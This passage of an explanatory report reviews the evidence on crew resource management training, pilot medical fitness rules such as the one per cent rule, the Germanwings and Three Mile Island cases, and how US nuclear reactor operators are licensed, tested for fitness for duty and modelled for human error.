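Most of these errors are minor. Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues describe audits at three airlines in *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*. Just over half of the errors were deliberate departures from procedure, such as running through a checklist from memory, and only about 2 per cent of those had any consequence. Errors due to a lack of skill or knowledge were much rarer but usually had consequences.

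Airline safety clearly does not depend on error-free pilots, since the audits show that errors are routine, while fatal accidents are very rare. But even after decades of CRM, crews do not reliably catch their own mistakes, and they miss or ignore nearly half of them. The true figures may be worse, because an observer in the cockpit probably makes crews more careful, whatever the airline has promised.

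### Does the training work?

Researchers usually grade training by whether people liked it, whether they learned anything, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organisation gets better results, which here means fewer accidents. The evidence for CRM gets thinner towards the end of that list.

*Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management training in aviation. Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and changed their behaviour in the intended direction. But the reviewers could not determine the effect on safety, and they urged the industry to demand better evaluations. A second review led by Salas, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), covered 28 more accounts, including some from medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. Trainees were still positive,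 but the effects on learning and behaviour were mixed, and the reviewers again could not establish an effect on safety.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, estimate the size of the effects more reliably. Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations in 2008 and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium one on knowledge. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) did the same for emergency and other acute medicine. It found large effects on knowledge and behaviour but only a small one on attitudes, and too little evidence to tell whether patients did better.

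The evidence that the training changes behaviour is therefore fairly good, but many of the studies measured behaviour in simulators, where crews knew they were being assessed on teamwork. Helmreich and colleagues reported that audits of ordinary flights also showed improvements when airlines combined the classroom course with simulator practice and regular refreshers. However, these researchers had helped develop the training they were evaluating.

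But they also described its failures. Pilots' acceptance of the basic ideas declined over several years, even with refresher training. Every airline had a few pilots who rejected CRM. Their colleagues knew who they were, but remedial courses did little for them. American courses also worked less well in countries where juniors consider it disrespectful to question a superior, so a first officer there may understand the five-part statement and still not say it.

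Outside aviation, the research is weaker still. *How Did Crew Resource Management Take-Off Outside of the Cockpit?* (Havinga, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies from shipping, nuclear power, oil and gas, and air traffic control. It found 42 papers that described CRM programmes, but only 15 that could be used to examine how the programmes had been evaluated. Most evaluations had serious flaws, and many used measures that did not match the programme's explanation of how it would improve safety.

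### Surgical teams in the veterans' hospitals

Surgery offers a better chance of detecting an effect on deaths, because patients die after operations far more often than airliners crash. The US Veterans Health Administration adapted CRM for its operating theatres and introduced it in stages from 2006. Each hospital closed its theatres for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge one another over safety and to use checklists to guide a briefing before each operation and a debriefing afterwards. Coaches phoned each hospital every quarter for a year to check its progress.

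*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had received the training with 34 still waiting for it. It covered about 182,000 operations, and the death rates below are adjusted for how ill the patients were.

| | Deaths per 1,000 operations, before | Deaths per 1,000 operations, after | Reduction in annual mortality |
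|---|---|---|---|
| 74 trained hospitals | 17 | 14 | 18% |
| 34 hospitals not yet trained | 15 | 14 | 7% |

Mortality fell by three deaths per 1,000 operations in the trained hospitals and by one in the others, so the training may have prevented about two deaths per 1,000. In a separate calculation, each additional quarter in the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations, which also comes to two over a year.

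The comparison group makes this much better evidence than a before-and-after study. Without it, the whole 18 per cent would have looked like the effect of training. But the order of training depended on scheduling and on how ready each hospital was, rather than on chance, and a hospital that is ready for team training may be improving anyway. The trained hospitals also started with a higher death rate than the rest and ended with the same one. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average, which could account for some of the difference. However, Neily and colleagues still found a larger decline in the trained group when they matched hospitals with similar starting points.

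Even if the programme saved lives, it is hard to know which part was responsible. A checklist can remind a surgeon to give antibiotics without anyone having to challenge a colleague. The study is therefore good evidence for the programme as a whole, but weaker evidence for training people to speak up.

### Is CRM accepted on faith?

No comparable study exists for airline accidents, and sceptics can point to how CRM was adopted. Airlines took it up because it seemed an obvious answer to crashes like the one at Portland, and the FAA made it compulsory for airline crews in 1998 without a trial showing that it prevented accidents.

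Advocates have sometimes cited before-and-after figures, such as those from the US Air Force's transport command, which had about half as many accidents in the five years after it introduced CRM as in the five years before. But Chidester, Foushee and colleagues (1990) cautioned against treating a fall at a single organisation as proof that CRM works. As with simulator checks, accidents are few and much else changes over the same period. An organisation is also more likely to start a safety programme after a run of accidents, when its record would probably have improved anyway.

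A proper trial of whether CRM prevents fatal accidents would need an enormous number of flights. Suppose CRM halves the rate of fatal accidents, so that airlines without it would have twice the 2024 rate of one in 5.8 million flights. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 140 million flights by crews with CRM training and another 140 million by crews without it. Together, that is nearly seven years of all the world's airline traffic. An airline with 500,000 flights a year would need more than five centuries, and a smaller effect would take even longer to detect.

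Accident rates would look much the same whether or not CRM worked, so the lack of proof from them is only weak evidence against it. The case for CRM has to rest on other evidence. Investigators have repeatedly found that a crew member knew something vital and did not get it across. Training makes people more likely to speak up, at least for a while. The surgical study suggests that this can save lives, and the training costs little compared with the loss of an aircraft.

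Pilots also cite United Airlines flight 232, which lost all its hydraulic systems over Iowa in 1989, leaving the normal flight controls useless. The captain, Al Haynes, had no procedure to follow. He took suggestions from everyone in the cockpit, including an instructor who had been travelling as a passenger. The instructor steered by adjusting the power of the two remaining engines. The aircraft broke up on landing at Sioux City, but 184 of the 296 people survived. Haynes gave much of the credit to CRM. He may well have been right, but nobody can know how he would have behaved without the training.

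This evidence justifies the training, and it would be reckless to abolish it for lack of a trial. But the evidence is not sufficient to quantify the training's effect. An assessor would have no data to support assuming that a second pilot stops 99 per cent of the first pilot's errors, and the audits suggest that the true figure is far lower.

### What a second crew member has to be like

CRM works only if crew members notice different things. In the Tenerife cockpit all three men could hear the radio, but only the flight engineer seems to have worked out what Pan Am's message meant. At Portland all three crew members focused on the landing gear, so they gave little more protection than one person would have. Crews divide up tasks partly to keep their attention, and so their errors, independent.

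They must also be open to persuasion. A captain can hear an objection he has never considered, recognise that it is right and change course within seconds. The Drongos show what happens when a captain won't. The FAA's position is that AI cannot be part of CRM, though researchers have begun experiments on teams of AI agents.

Finally, CRM teaches people how to raise an alarm, on the assumption that they want to. A first officer should have a powerful reason to speak up, because keeping quiet about a fatal mistake will probably kill him too. Tenerife and Portland show that deference can be stronger, at least until the danger is unmistakable. Surgical teams aren't in danger themselves, so sharing the danger doesn't seem to be essential, but nurses and surgeons care what happens to their patients and have reputations and careers to lose.

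## Medical fitness rules and the one per cent rule

A pilot can also fail without making a mistake, by having a heart attack or food poisoning. Doctors cannot rule this out, so in many countries they try to keep the risk of sudden illness below a numerical limit set by the regulator. No regulator sets such a limit on how often a pilot may misjudge a situation.

### The periodic medical

Airline pilots in Britain and the EU renew their medical certificates every year until they are 60, and every six months after that. American airline captains renew theirs every six months from the age of 40. A doctor who specialises in aviation medicine asks about past illnesses, current symptoms and medicines, examines the pilot, and orders further tests if something looks wrong.

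Evans and Radcliffe explain in *The annual incapacitation rate of commercial pilots* (2012) that the doctor uses the examination to check that the pilot is physically able to do the job now, including in an emergency, and to estimate the risk that the pilot will become incapacitated before the certificate runs out.

Between examinations, pilots have to judge their own health. Under British law, they must not fly if they suspect they are unfit, and they must report any illness that lasts 21 days or more. Many also use a checklist before each flight that covers illness, medication, stress, alcohol, fatigue and eating.

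Early medical standards were stricter but less scientific. According to *Assessing aeromedical risk* (Gray, Bron and colleagues, 2019), they were meant to remove anyone with an identifiable medical risk, often on little evidence. Aviation lost so many experienced people as a result that boards of senior doctors began to allow exceptions, relying on clinical experience. In 1973 Ian Anderson, a British doctor who had joined the Royal Canadian Air Force, proposed a more objective method. He suggested that doctors accept about the same risk that aeronautical engineers accepted for fatal accidents, which was then one in 10 million flying hours.

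In the 1980s, a British workshop on heart disease in pilots turned this idea into the one per cent rule. Under the rule, a pilot may fly in a two-pilot crew only if her risk of sudden incapacitation is no more than 1 per cent a year.

### From ten million hours to one per cent

*Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter in the medical manual of the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), gives the full derivation. It starts from a target of at most one fatal accident, from any cause, per 10 million flying hours. Human failure may account for no more than a tenth of that risk, and medical incapacitation for no more than a tenth of the human share. That leaves at most one fatal accident from incapacitation per billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

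The next step is to estimate how many incapacitations it takes to cause one crash. The rule assumes that a flight lasts an hour and that only the first and last three minutes are critical, because the aircraft is close to the ground. If incapacitations happen at random times, one in ten falls within those six minutes. The rule also assumes that the second pilot fails to take over safely one time in 100 during the critical minutes, and never during the rest of the flight.

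Let *r* be the chance per hour that a pilot becomes incapacitated. The target is met when

*r* × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹, so *r* = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million per hour.

A year has 8,760 hours, roughly 10,000, so a risk of one in a million per hour is about 1 per cent a year. The calculation uses every hour of the year, not just flying hours, because a pilot can fall ill at home as easily as at work. A pilot with a 1 per cent annual risk who flies 1,000 hours a year has about a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming incapacitated in flight that year.

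This reasoning has a small flaw because either pilot can fall ill. If both are at the risk limit, the chance that one is incapacitated is two in a million per hour, and the expected accident rate is twice the target. In practice, most pilots are well below the limit.

### A human held to a machine's standard

One per billion hours is also the target for the worst failures of airliner systems, because the doctors borrowed their method from the engineers. *Return to flying after coronary artery disease*, a report on Malaysian pilots, describes the human as a "system" with an acceptable failure risk, like any other part of the aircraft. In *Acceptable Aeromedical Risk for Pilots*, a talk for ICAO, Evans (2009) quoted John Chaplin, a former British safety regulator, who said that flying only has to be "safe enough".

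The double-standard objection therefore needs some correction, because regulators do hold humans to a number, one derived from standards for machines. But that number covers only one kind of human failure. According to the ICAO chapter, most accidents result from some kind of human failure, so the one-tenth share in the derivation is a target rather than the actual share of accidents.

The one per cent rule makes medical decisions more consistent. Gray and colleagues give the example of a 49-year-old military transport pilot with narrowed but unblocked coronary arteries. An older standard might have ended his career. Studies of similar patients suggested that his risk of heart attack or sudden death would be between 0.5 and 1 per cent a year if he stopped smoking, exercised and took a statin. At that level of risk he might safely return to flying with another pilot, but the risk would be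 unacceptable if he started smoking again.

### How often pilots fall ill

Evans and Radcliffe counted every known incapacitation, on duty or off, among Britain's 16,145 professional pilots in 2004. There were 40, including four sudden deaths, a rate of 0.25 per cent a year. That is a quarter of the limit, but the rate rises steeply with age.

| Age of male pilots | Number of pilots | Incapacitations in 2004 | Annual rate |
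|---|---|---|---|
| 20s | 1,788 | 2 | 0.11% |
| 30s | 5,158 | 6 | 0.12% |
| 40s | 4,835 | 11 | 0.23% |
| 50s | 3,123 | 13 | 0.42% |
| 60s | 581 | 7 | 1.20% |

On these figures, the average pilot in his sixties fails the one per cent rule, though seven cases are too few to be sure. The true rates are probably higher at every age, because the count depended largely on pilots reporting their own illnesses and left out short episodes at home.

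American figures are similar. *In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher, 2004) found 39 incapacitations and 11 milder impairments between 1993 and 1998, or 0.058 per 100,000 flying hours. That is about one in 1.7 million hours, within the rule's limit of one in a million. The British rate works out at about one in 3.5 million.

Doctors are much worse at predicting who will fall ill. In *Cardiac Inflight Incapacitations of U.S. Airline Pilots* (2018), DeJohn, Mills and Hathaway compared 173 airline pilots who had become incapacitated in flight over 21 years with colleagues of the same age. Twenty-three of the cases were cardiac, and nine of those pilots died. Known heart conditions did not reliably predict which pilots would be affected. The medicals may still be useful, because doctors had already grounded the pilots with the most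 serious heart disease, which kept them out of the comparison. But all the incapacitations in the British study happened between medicals, to people who had passed.

### How often the second pilot saves the flight

Most of the protection in the rule comes from the second pilot, and the figure of one failure in 100 is based on a single experiment. In 1984 P. J. C. Chapman, the medical director of a British airline, reported on more than 1,300 simulator exercises in which one pilot pretended to become subtly incapacitated at a critical moment. Nothing else went wrong in 800 of the exercises, and two of those 800 ended in a crash, or one in 400. The pilots knew that an incapacitation was coming, so the rule assumes that real crews would fail four times as often, or once in 100.

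That margin is smaller than it looks. With only two crashes in 800 exercises, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 127, before allowing for surprise. In the other 500 exercises the aircraft also had a major technical fault, and eight of them, about one in 60, ended in a crash. In an earlier American experiment described by DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher, crews took a minute and a half on average to notice a subtle incapacitation, and a quarter of the sessions ended in a simulated accident. If real crews had accidents that often, a pilot at the 1 per cent limit would cause 25 times as many fatal accidents as the target allows.

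Real cases are more encouraging. Between 1961 and 1968, 17 airline pilots are known to have died of heart disease on duty, and five of those cases ended in accidents, four of them fatal. In the 1970s, ICAO began to require that crews train for a pilot's incapacitation. When five pilots died in the cockpits of scheduled US airliners between 1993 and 1998, none of the aircraft was damaged.

In the American count from the same period, two of the 50 medical events led to accidents, or one in 25, while the rule predicts one in 1,000. But nobody died in either accident, and neither cause was strictly medical. One pilot was wearing unsuitable contact lenses and the other was tired. With no fatal accidents in 50 events, the 3/*n* rule shows only that fewer than one in 17 is fatal, so the data neither confirm nor refute the one-in-1,000 assumption.

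Australian records make the value of a second pilot clearer. Newman (2007), in *Pilot Incapacitation*, found 98 medical events between 1975 and early 2006, of which 29 were on airline flights. Ten of these events ended in fatal accidents, and in all ten the pilot was flying alone. Small private aircraft differ from airliners in other ways, and private pilots may not report feeling briefly unwell, which would make the fatal share look larger. Even so, a heart attack is more dangerous when nobody else on board can land the aircraft.

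A second pilot gives less protection when the same cause can incapacitate both pilots. One of the ten Australian accidents killed eight people, probably because everyone on board was short of oxygen, which would have affected a second pilot too. Stomach illness is the most common cause of incapacitation, so the ICAO chapter recommends that the two pilots eat different meals.

### Recalculating the rule

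The FAA had never adopted the one per cent rule, but two of its staff, Greenhaw and Tvaryanas, tested each of the rule's assumptions against newer data in *Refreshing the “1% Rule” as the Basis for an AAM Acceptable Level* (2023). They used an average flight of two hours and counted only the time below 1,500 feet as critical, which reduced the critical share of the flight from 10 per cent to 3 per cent. If the second pilot still fails one time in 100, a pilot with a 1 per cent annual risk would cause 0.35 fatal accidents per billion hours, about a third of the old limit.

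On those figures, a pilot with an almost 3 per cent risk could meet the original target. If the second pilot fails only one time in 400, as in Chapman's simpler exercises, the limit rises to 11.4 per cent. Canada already accepts a 2 per cent risk, or 5 per cent if the pilot flies with a certified safety co-pilot. The calculation was a proposal, not FAA policy. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas suggested repeating the simulator experiment before relying on it.

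They also identified a weak assumption, that an incapacitation at cruising height never causes a crash. Cruise takes up 97 per cent of the flight in the new calculation, so if even one in 1,000 of these incapacitations caused a crash, the expected accident rate would rise more than fourfold, to about 1.5 per billion hours. A pilot with a 1 per cent annual risk of incapacitation would then no longer meet the target.

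This matters for proposals to let one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. *Aeromedical concerns with extended minimum crew operations* (2025), from the American pilots' union ALPA, points out that the present medical rules rely on a second pilot to reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000.

### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 was cruising at 38,000 feet on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf when the captain left the co-pilot alone in the cockpit. The co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain asked to be let back in, knocked, and then tried to break the door down. The co-pilot did not answer him or the air traffic controllers. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

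Airlines had fitted stronger cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Crew outside could open them with an emergency code if both pilots collapsed, but a pilot inside could override the code with a switch, in case a hijacker had forced someone to reveal it. The designers had not planned for an attacker who was already in the cockpit.

The one per cent rule offers almost no protection against such an act. A pilot who means to crash does not have to wait for a critical phase, so the factor of ten disappears. If he also locks out his colleague, the factor of 100 disappears too. The limit on his annual risk would then have to fall a thousandfold, from one in 100 to one in 100,000. Even that is too high, because the rule spreads the risk over every hour of the year, and a pilot can crash an aircraft only while flying it. For someone who flies 1,000 hours a year, the limit would be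 one in a million.

No doctor can measure a risk that small. If one pilot in 100,000 is dangerous, a psychiatric test that identified every dangerous pilot and wrongly flagged only one in 100 of the others would ground about 1,000 harmless pilots for each dangerous one. Real tests are much less accurate. Evans, who promoted the one per cent rule at ICAO, conceded in his 2009 talk that psychiatry in particular does not suit numerical analysis.

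### What the doctors knew

In their final report, published in March 2016, French investigators wrote that the co-pilot had suffered from depression during his training. In 2009 the German authorities restored his medical certificate on condition that it would become invalid if he relapsed. The doctors who carried out his later medicals knew about this history and found him fit each time. He passed his last medical in July 2014, about five months before his symptoms returned.

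From December 2014 he consulted several private doctors. One referred him to a psychotherapist and a psychiatrist, and two weeks before the crash diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. A psychiatrist prescribed antidepressants. Doctors also signed him off work, but he did not give his employer all the sick notes, and police found a torn-up one that covered the day of the crash.

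None of these doctors told the aviation authorities. Under German law, doctors could be imprisoned for breaking a patient's confidence without good reason. They could break it to avert a serious danger, but the law gave them little guidance on when this was justified. So the doctors who knew how ill he was had no clear duty to report it, and those who could have stopped him flying depended on him to tell them.

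### Two people in the cockpit

Within three days of the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that two people, including at least one pilot, be in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant would take her place. Vuorio, Laukkala and colleagues describe in *On doctors' accountability and flight deck safety* (2015) how the practice spread worldwide, though a few countries already had it. A very similar crash in Namibia in November 2013 had not prompted such a change. The captain of a LAM Mozambique aircraft had set the autopilot to descend below ground level while his co-pilot pounded on the cockpit door.

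The arrangement is weaker than the military two-person rule for nuclear weapons, under which each person must be able to recognise a wrong act by the other. A flight attendant may not know what a pilot is doing to the autopilot, but she can open the door, and her presence may deter him. Even trained colleagues cannot always stop a determined pilot. In 1982 the captain of Japan Airlines flight 350 crashed the aircraft into Tokyo Bay while his co-pilot and flight engineer struggled with him, and 24 people died. He had paranoid schizophrenia, and an airline doctor had wrongly allowed him to return to work.

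In 2016 the European agency relaxed its advice and let airlines decide after assessing the risks. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the two-person requirement at its airlines in 2017. Critics had argued that swapping crew members kept the cockpit door open for longer and gave more people access to the controls. Both sides were weighing events too rare to show which risk was greater. Vuorio and colleagues supported the requirement, but saw it as a last-moment defence and wanted doctors to detect ill pilots much earlier.

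### Pilots who hide illness

Earlier detection depends on pilots telling doctors the truth, and a pilot who does so may lose her income. Pilots have long feared this. One researcher followed 1,000 British airline pilots from 1954 to 1965 and found that 73 lost their careers for medical reasons, almost half of them psychiatric.

In an anonymous survey that Harvard researchers published in 2016, 12.6 per cent of about 1,850 pilots had symptoms that met the threshold for probable depression. About 4 per cent had recently thought about self-harm or being better off dead. In 2022, William Hoffman and colleagues published a survey of 3,765 American pilots. Fifty-six per cent said they had avoided medical care for fear of losing their certificate, and 27 per cent admitted withholding or misrepresenting information on a health questionnaire.

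Both surveys were voluntary, so pilots with a grievance against the medical system may have been more likely to take part. Hoffman's sample also included many people who did not fly for airlines. But if even a tenth of airline pilots conceal something, official counts of illness are too low, probably most of all for mental illness. Psychiatric causes were already prominent in the British study, where panic, anxiety or stress accounted for six of the 16 events that began in an aircraft or simulator and led pilots to report themselves unfit.

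If doctors must report every depressed pilot, regulators may find more of the dangerous ones, but other pilots will avoid doctors and go untreated. The French investigators therefore recommended clearer rules on confidentiality, support programmes, and help for pilots who lose their licences. EU rules that took effect in 2021 require airlines to assess pilots psychologically before they start work and to give them access to a support programme, which other pilots usually help run.

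The United States acted later, after a near-disaster in October 2023. An off-duty pilot travelling in the spare cockpit seat of a Horizon Air flight tried to shut down both engines, and the crew stopped him. He had taken hallucinogenic mushrooms two days earlier, and said that he had long been depressed but had not sought treatment because he feared losing his career. An FAA committee responded in April 2024 with 24 recommendations, including letting pilots disclose mental illness without punishment and no longer requiring them to report talking therapy. The agency also widened the list of antidepressants that pilots may take. In September 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require the FAA to act on the committee's recommendations within two years.

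It will be hard to tell whether such reforms make pilots more candid, because those who still hide an illness do not appear in the records. *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation* (Woodruff, Thatcher and colleagues, 2026) still describes pilots' reluctance to disclose mental illness as an obstacle to detecting it before a flight. The researchers work for Collins Aerospace, which makes cockpit electronics, and propose sensors that would monitor a pilot's heart, breathing and behaviour in the air. The sensors are meant to detect sudden problems such as a heart attack or lack of oxygen, not to diagnose long-term illness, and aviation has no certification standards for them yet.

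### Air India flight 171

The Air India crash at Ahmedabad in June 2025 killed 260 people, including 19 on the ground. A month later, a preliminary report from India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau found that both fuel-control switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" just after takeoff, which starved the engines of fuel. It did not establish why the switches had moved.

A year after the crash, the bureau was still analysing the evidence and asked the media and the public not to draw premature conclusions (IANS, *Ahmedabad plane crash*, 2026). On 18 November 2026, the government told India's Supreme Court that the investigation was in its final stages and asked for another two to three weeks (Mohanty, *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages': Centre tells SC*, 2026). The captain's father and a safety organisation have asked the court for an independent investigation.

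The bureau says it carried out a psychological autopsy, a reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind, but the final report was not public on 18 November. Without an official finding on why the switches moved, the crash is not evidence that a pilot acted deliberately or that a medical examination missed something.

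## Nuclear power plant operators: licences, requalification and fitness for duty

The one per cent rule for pilots covers illness but not bad judgement. Nuclear engineers do estimate how often people will misjudge a situation, because a reactor's risk model must include its operators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also licenses each operator individually. The NRC built much of its present system in response to an accident in which the operators had met the standards of the time.

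### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The indicator light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed.

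Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. But the operators cut the flow sharply, because one gauge appeared to show too much water in the system and their training had stressed the danger of overfilling it. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

That October, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny reported that the plant's training programme had met the NRC's standards. Its candidates had scored above the national average in the licensing examinations, but they had trained on a simulator in Virginia that nobody had programmed to reproduce such an accident. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the crew there had also cut the emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer had warned colleagues about this mistake, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile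 Island.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC raised the pass mark for the written examination from 70 to 80 per cent, and plants acquired simulators that copied their own control rooms. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants, improve training and spread news of incidents. Engineers also rewrote the emergency procedures, which had worked only if the operators first identified the accident correctly. Under the new procedures, operators check vital functions, such as core cooling, and restore any that are failing, even if they don't yet know the cause.

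### Getting a licence

A typical training class lasts about 18 months. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* requires a trainee to have made at least five significant changes to the reactor's power, either at the plant or on its simulator, before applying for a licence. A doctor must also certify that her health is unlikely to cause a dangerous error, and she needs a new medical examination every two years.

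In the written exam, a candidate for an operator's licence has six hours to answer 75 multiple-choice questions. A candidate for a senior operator's licence, which covers supervising others, answers 25 more. Both need 80 per cent overall, and the senior candidate also needs 70 per cent on the extra questions.

The candidate then walks through 15 tasks, some in the control room or simulator and others out in the plant. In some tasks, the usual method fails and she has to find the alternative in the plant's procedures. Operators often ask a colleague to check a step before they take it. She may ask the examiner to do this, but the examiner will only acknowledge what she proposes, whether it is right or wrong.

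Finally, she and a crew work through two or three simulator scenarios of 60 to 90 minutes each. Examiners grade each applicant separately. If she starts to make a mistake and a colleague corrects it, the examiners still count it against her. If she notices a colleague's mistake and does nothing, they may conclude that she agreed with it.

Examiners define the most important tasks in measurable terms. A standard that requires an operator to start a pump "if pressure falls below" 1,400 pounds per square inch also needs a lower limit at which the operator has failed. Without that limit, someone who waited until the pressure reached zero would technically have complied.

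Applicants used to take a separate examination in fundamentals, such as reactor physics and the behaviour of steam. The NRC ended it in September 2021 and now requires at least six questions on these subjects in the site's own written examination. After a formal dissent from within its staff, the agency agreed to study the effects of the change more closely. The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024) found that applicants who had taken the old examination averaged 88 per cent on the new questions, while those who had not averaged 86 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

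That is reassuring about the average applicant, but less so about the weakest. Of the 625 applicants, 23 answered no more than half of their fundamentals questions correctly. An applicant could miss all six fundamentals questions and still pass, because she can get 15 of the 75 questions wrong. Under the old system, she would have had to pass fundamentals separately. The NRC plans to collect data on the change until 2027.

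The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Performance Trends between Fiscal Years 2013 - 2022* reports 6,769 passes and 449 failures since 2007, a pass rate of 94 per cent. About three-quarters of the failures were in the written paper. In each of the last ten years covered, 98 to 100 per cent of reactor operators passed the operating test, which combines the walk-through and the simulator. The examination may still be demanding, because plants decide whom to put forward and usually give applicants a screening examination first. But given the scores at Three Mile Island, good results should not be treated as proof that operators can handle an accident.

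### Plants that write their own examinations

NRC staff and contractors once wrote every licensing examination. Since 1999, the rules have allowed plants to write them, and plants wrote 389 of the 424 examinations between fiscal years 2013 and 2022.

Plants write their own licensing examinations mainly because of staffing and scheduling. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback*, a set of answers to plants' questions, explains that the agency cannot afford enough examiners for every busy period. A plant that needs operators by a certain date has the best chance of meeting that date if it writes the examination itself. The NRC's standard letter to plants estimates 2,250 hours of work for an examination that the plant writes, compared with 400 for one that the NRC writes.

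Plants write the questions for the written test, and a plant that is short of operators has an interest in making it easy. The NRC therefore randomly samples the topics from a national catalogue of the knowledge and abilities that operators need, and an NRC examiner reviews the questions and can demand changes. Plants may grade the written test, subject to an NRC check, but NRC examiners conduct and grade the operating test. If the NRC loses confidence in a plant, it can take over the whole examination.

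Other rules are meant to stop examination questions from leaking. Cheating is a real danger, since US nuclear missile officers have cheated on their proficiency tests. Plant staff and contractors who see the questions must sign a security agreement and may not train the applicants until the examination is over. When one plant asked whether it could keep examination papers in a locked room with removable ceiling tiles, the NRC advised it to consider a locked filing cabinet if someone could climb over the wall unnoticed. The agency expects only reasonable precautions against accidental leaks and does not require plants to protect the papers from deliberate hacking.

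The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Operator Licensing Examination Process* (2024) found the agency's oversight effective and reliable, though four of the 15 policy queries it reviewed revealed gaps or unclear instructions. The auditors examined whether the NRC runs the process properly, which is easier to establish than whether the examination identifies people who would perform well in an accident. Pass rates also cannot show whether plants write easier examinations than the NRC does, because the NRC wrote only two to five a year for comparison.

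### Keeping the licence

A licence lasts six years. During that time the operator follows a requalification programme, with an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination every two years. She must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. If she falls short, she must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before she can work independently again. Most crews train for about one week in every five or six, far more than airline pilots do.

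The plant normally runs these tests itself. When the licence is due for renewal, the plant certifies that the operator has passed them and worked safely, and she does not usually take a new NRC examination. The employer therefore has more control over requalification than over the first licence, and the NRC relies mainly on inspecting each plant's programme every two years. According to the NRC's *Operator Licensing Program* (2017), inspectors spent an average of 94 hours at each plant they visited in 2016. They recorded nine problems that year, some involving the quality and security of the examinations.

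### Asleep at Peach Bottom

Being licensed to run a reactor does not ensure that an operator will stay awake on duty. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down both reactors at its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, after an informant reported that operators were sleeping in the control room. Investigators found that some had also played video games on duty, and that shift supervisors had tolerated this or joined in. Neither reactor restarted for two years. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million and also fined more than 30 operators.

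The operators were all qualified, and each shift had several people who could have woken or reported the others. These safeguards all failed at once because the operators shared the habit of sleeping on shift. The NRC also had inspectors based at the plant, but an informant had to expose the problem. Twenty years later, a security guard at Peach Bottom filmed his colleagues asleep. Someone had warned the NRC months earlier. The agency had passed the warning to the plant's owner, Exelon, which reported finding no evidence.

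### Fitness for duty

The NRC's fitness-for-duty rules determine whether a qualified person may work on a given day. Plants test workers for drugs and alcohol before giving them access, after certain accidents, whenever someone has reason to suspect them, and at random. Workers must not drink alcohol in the five hours before a shift. A worker who tests positive for drugs is excluded for at least 14 days the first time and for five years the second. Anyone who tries to cheat a test loses access permanently.

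Since 2009, plants have also had to enforce limits on working hours. Operators may not normally work more than 16 hours in any 24-hour period or 72 hours in any seven days, and they need a break of at least ten hours between most shifts. Supervisors and colleagues learn to recognise signs of drink, drugs, exhaustion or distress. They have a duty to report these signs, but as Peach Bottom showed, the duty protects a plant only if people take it seriously.

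Under the long-standing rules, a plant carries out enough random tests each year to cover half its workforce. Fewer than one random test in 100 is positive, and contractors test positive two to three times as often as the plants' own employees. The true rate of drug use is probably higher, because the figures leave out people who cheat successfully. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) reports that 25 to 30 per cent of the drug-testing violations found each year are attempts to cheat, usually with synthetic urine or someone else's.

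Random tests also miss most occasional users. Suppose a worker takes a drug once a month and it stays detectable for three days. He would test positive on about one day in ten. If he faces a random test once every two years on average, the chance of catching him in a given year is about 5 per cent. The tests are more likely to catch frequent users, and they may deter others.

Laboratories make mistakes too, so plants send them disguised samples whose contents are known. These samples reveal faults every year, including failures to detect drugs. Because many plants use the same few laboratories, a fault at one can be a common-cause failure that weakens testing at many reactors at once.

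### Calculating the chance of an error

In human reliability analysis, analysts assign a probability of failure to each important operator action and put it into the plant's risk model alongside the failure rates of pumps and valves. One widely used method is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC. The analyst starts with a failure probability of one in 100 for diagnosing the problem and one in 1,000 for carrying out the response, then multiplies these figures by factors for conditions such as stress, complexity and the quality of the procedures.

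Take a break in one of the thin tubes inside a steam generator. Radioactive water from the reactor leaks into the steam system and could escape into the air, so the crew must work out which steam generator is damaged and isolate it. The analyst doubles both probabilities for high stress and doubles them again for moderate complexity. She halves the first because the crew has procedures based on symptoms. This gives

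diagnosis: 0.01 × 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.02

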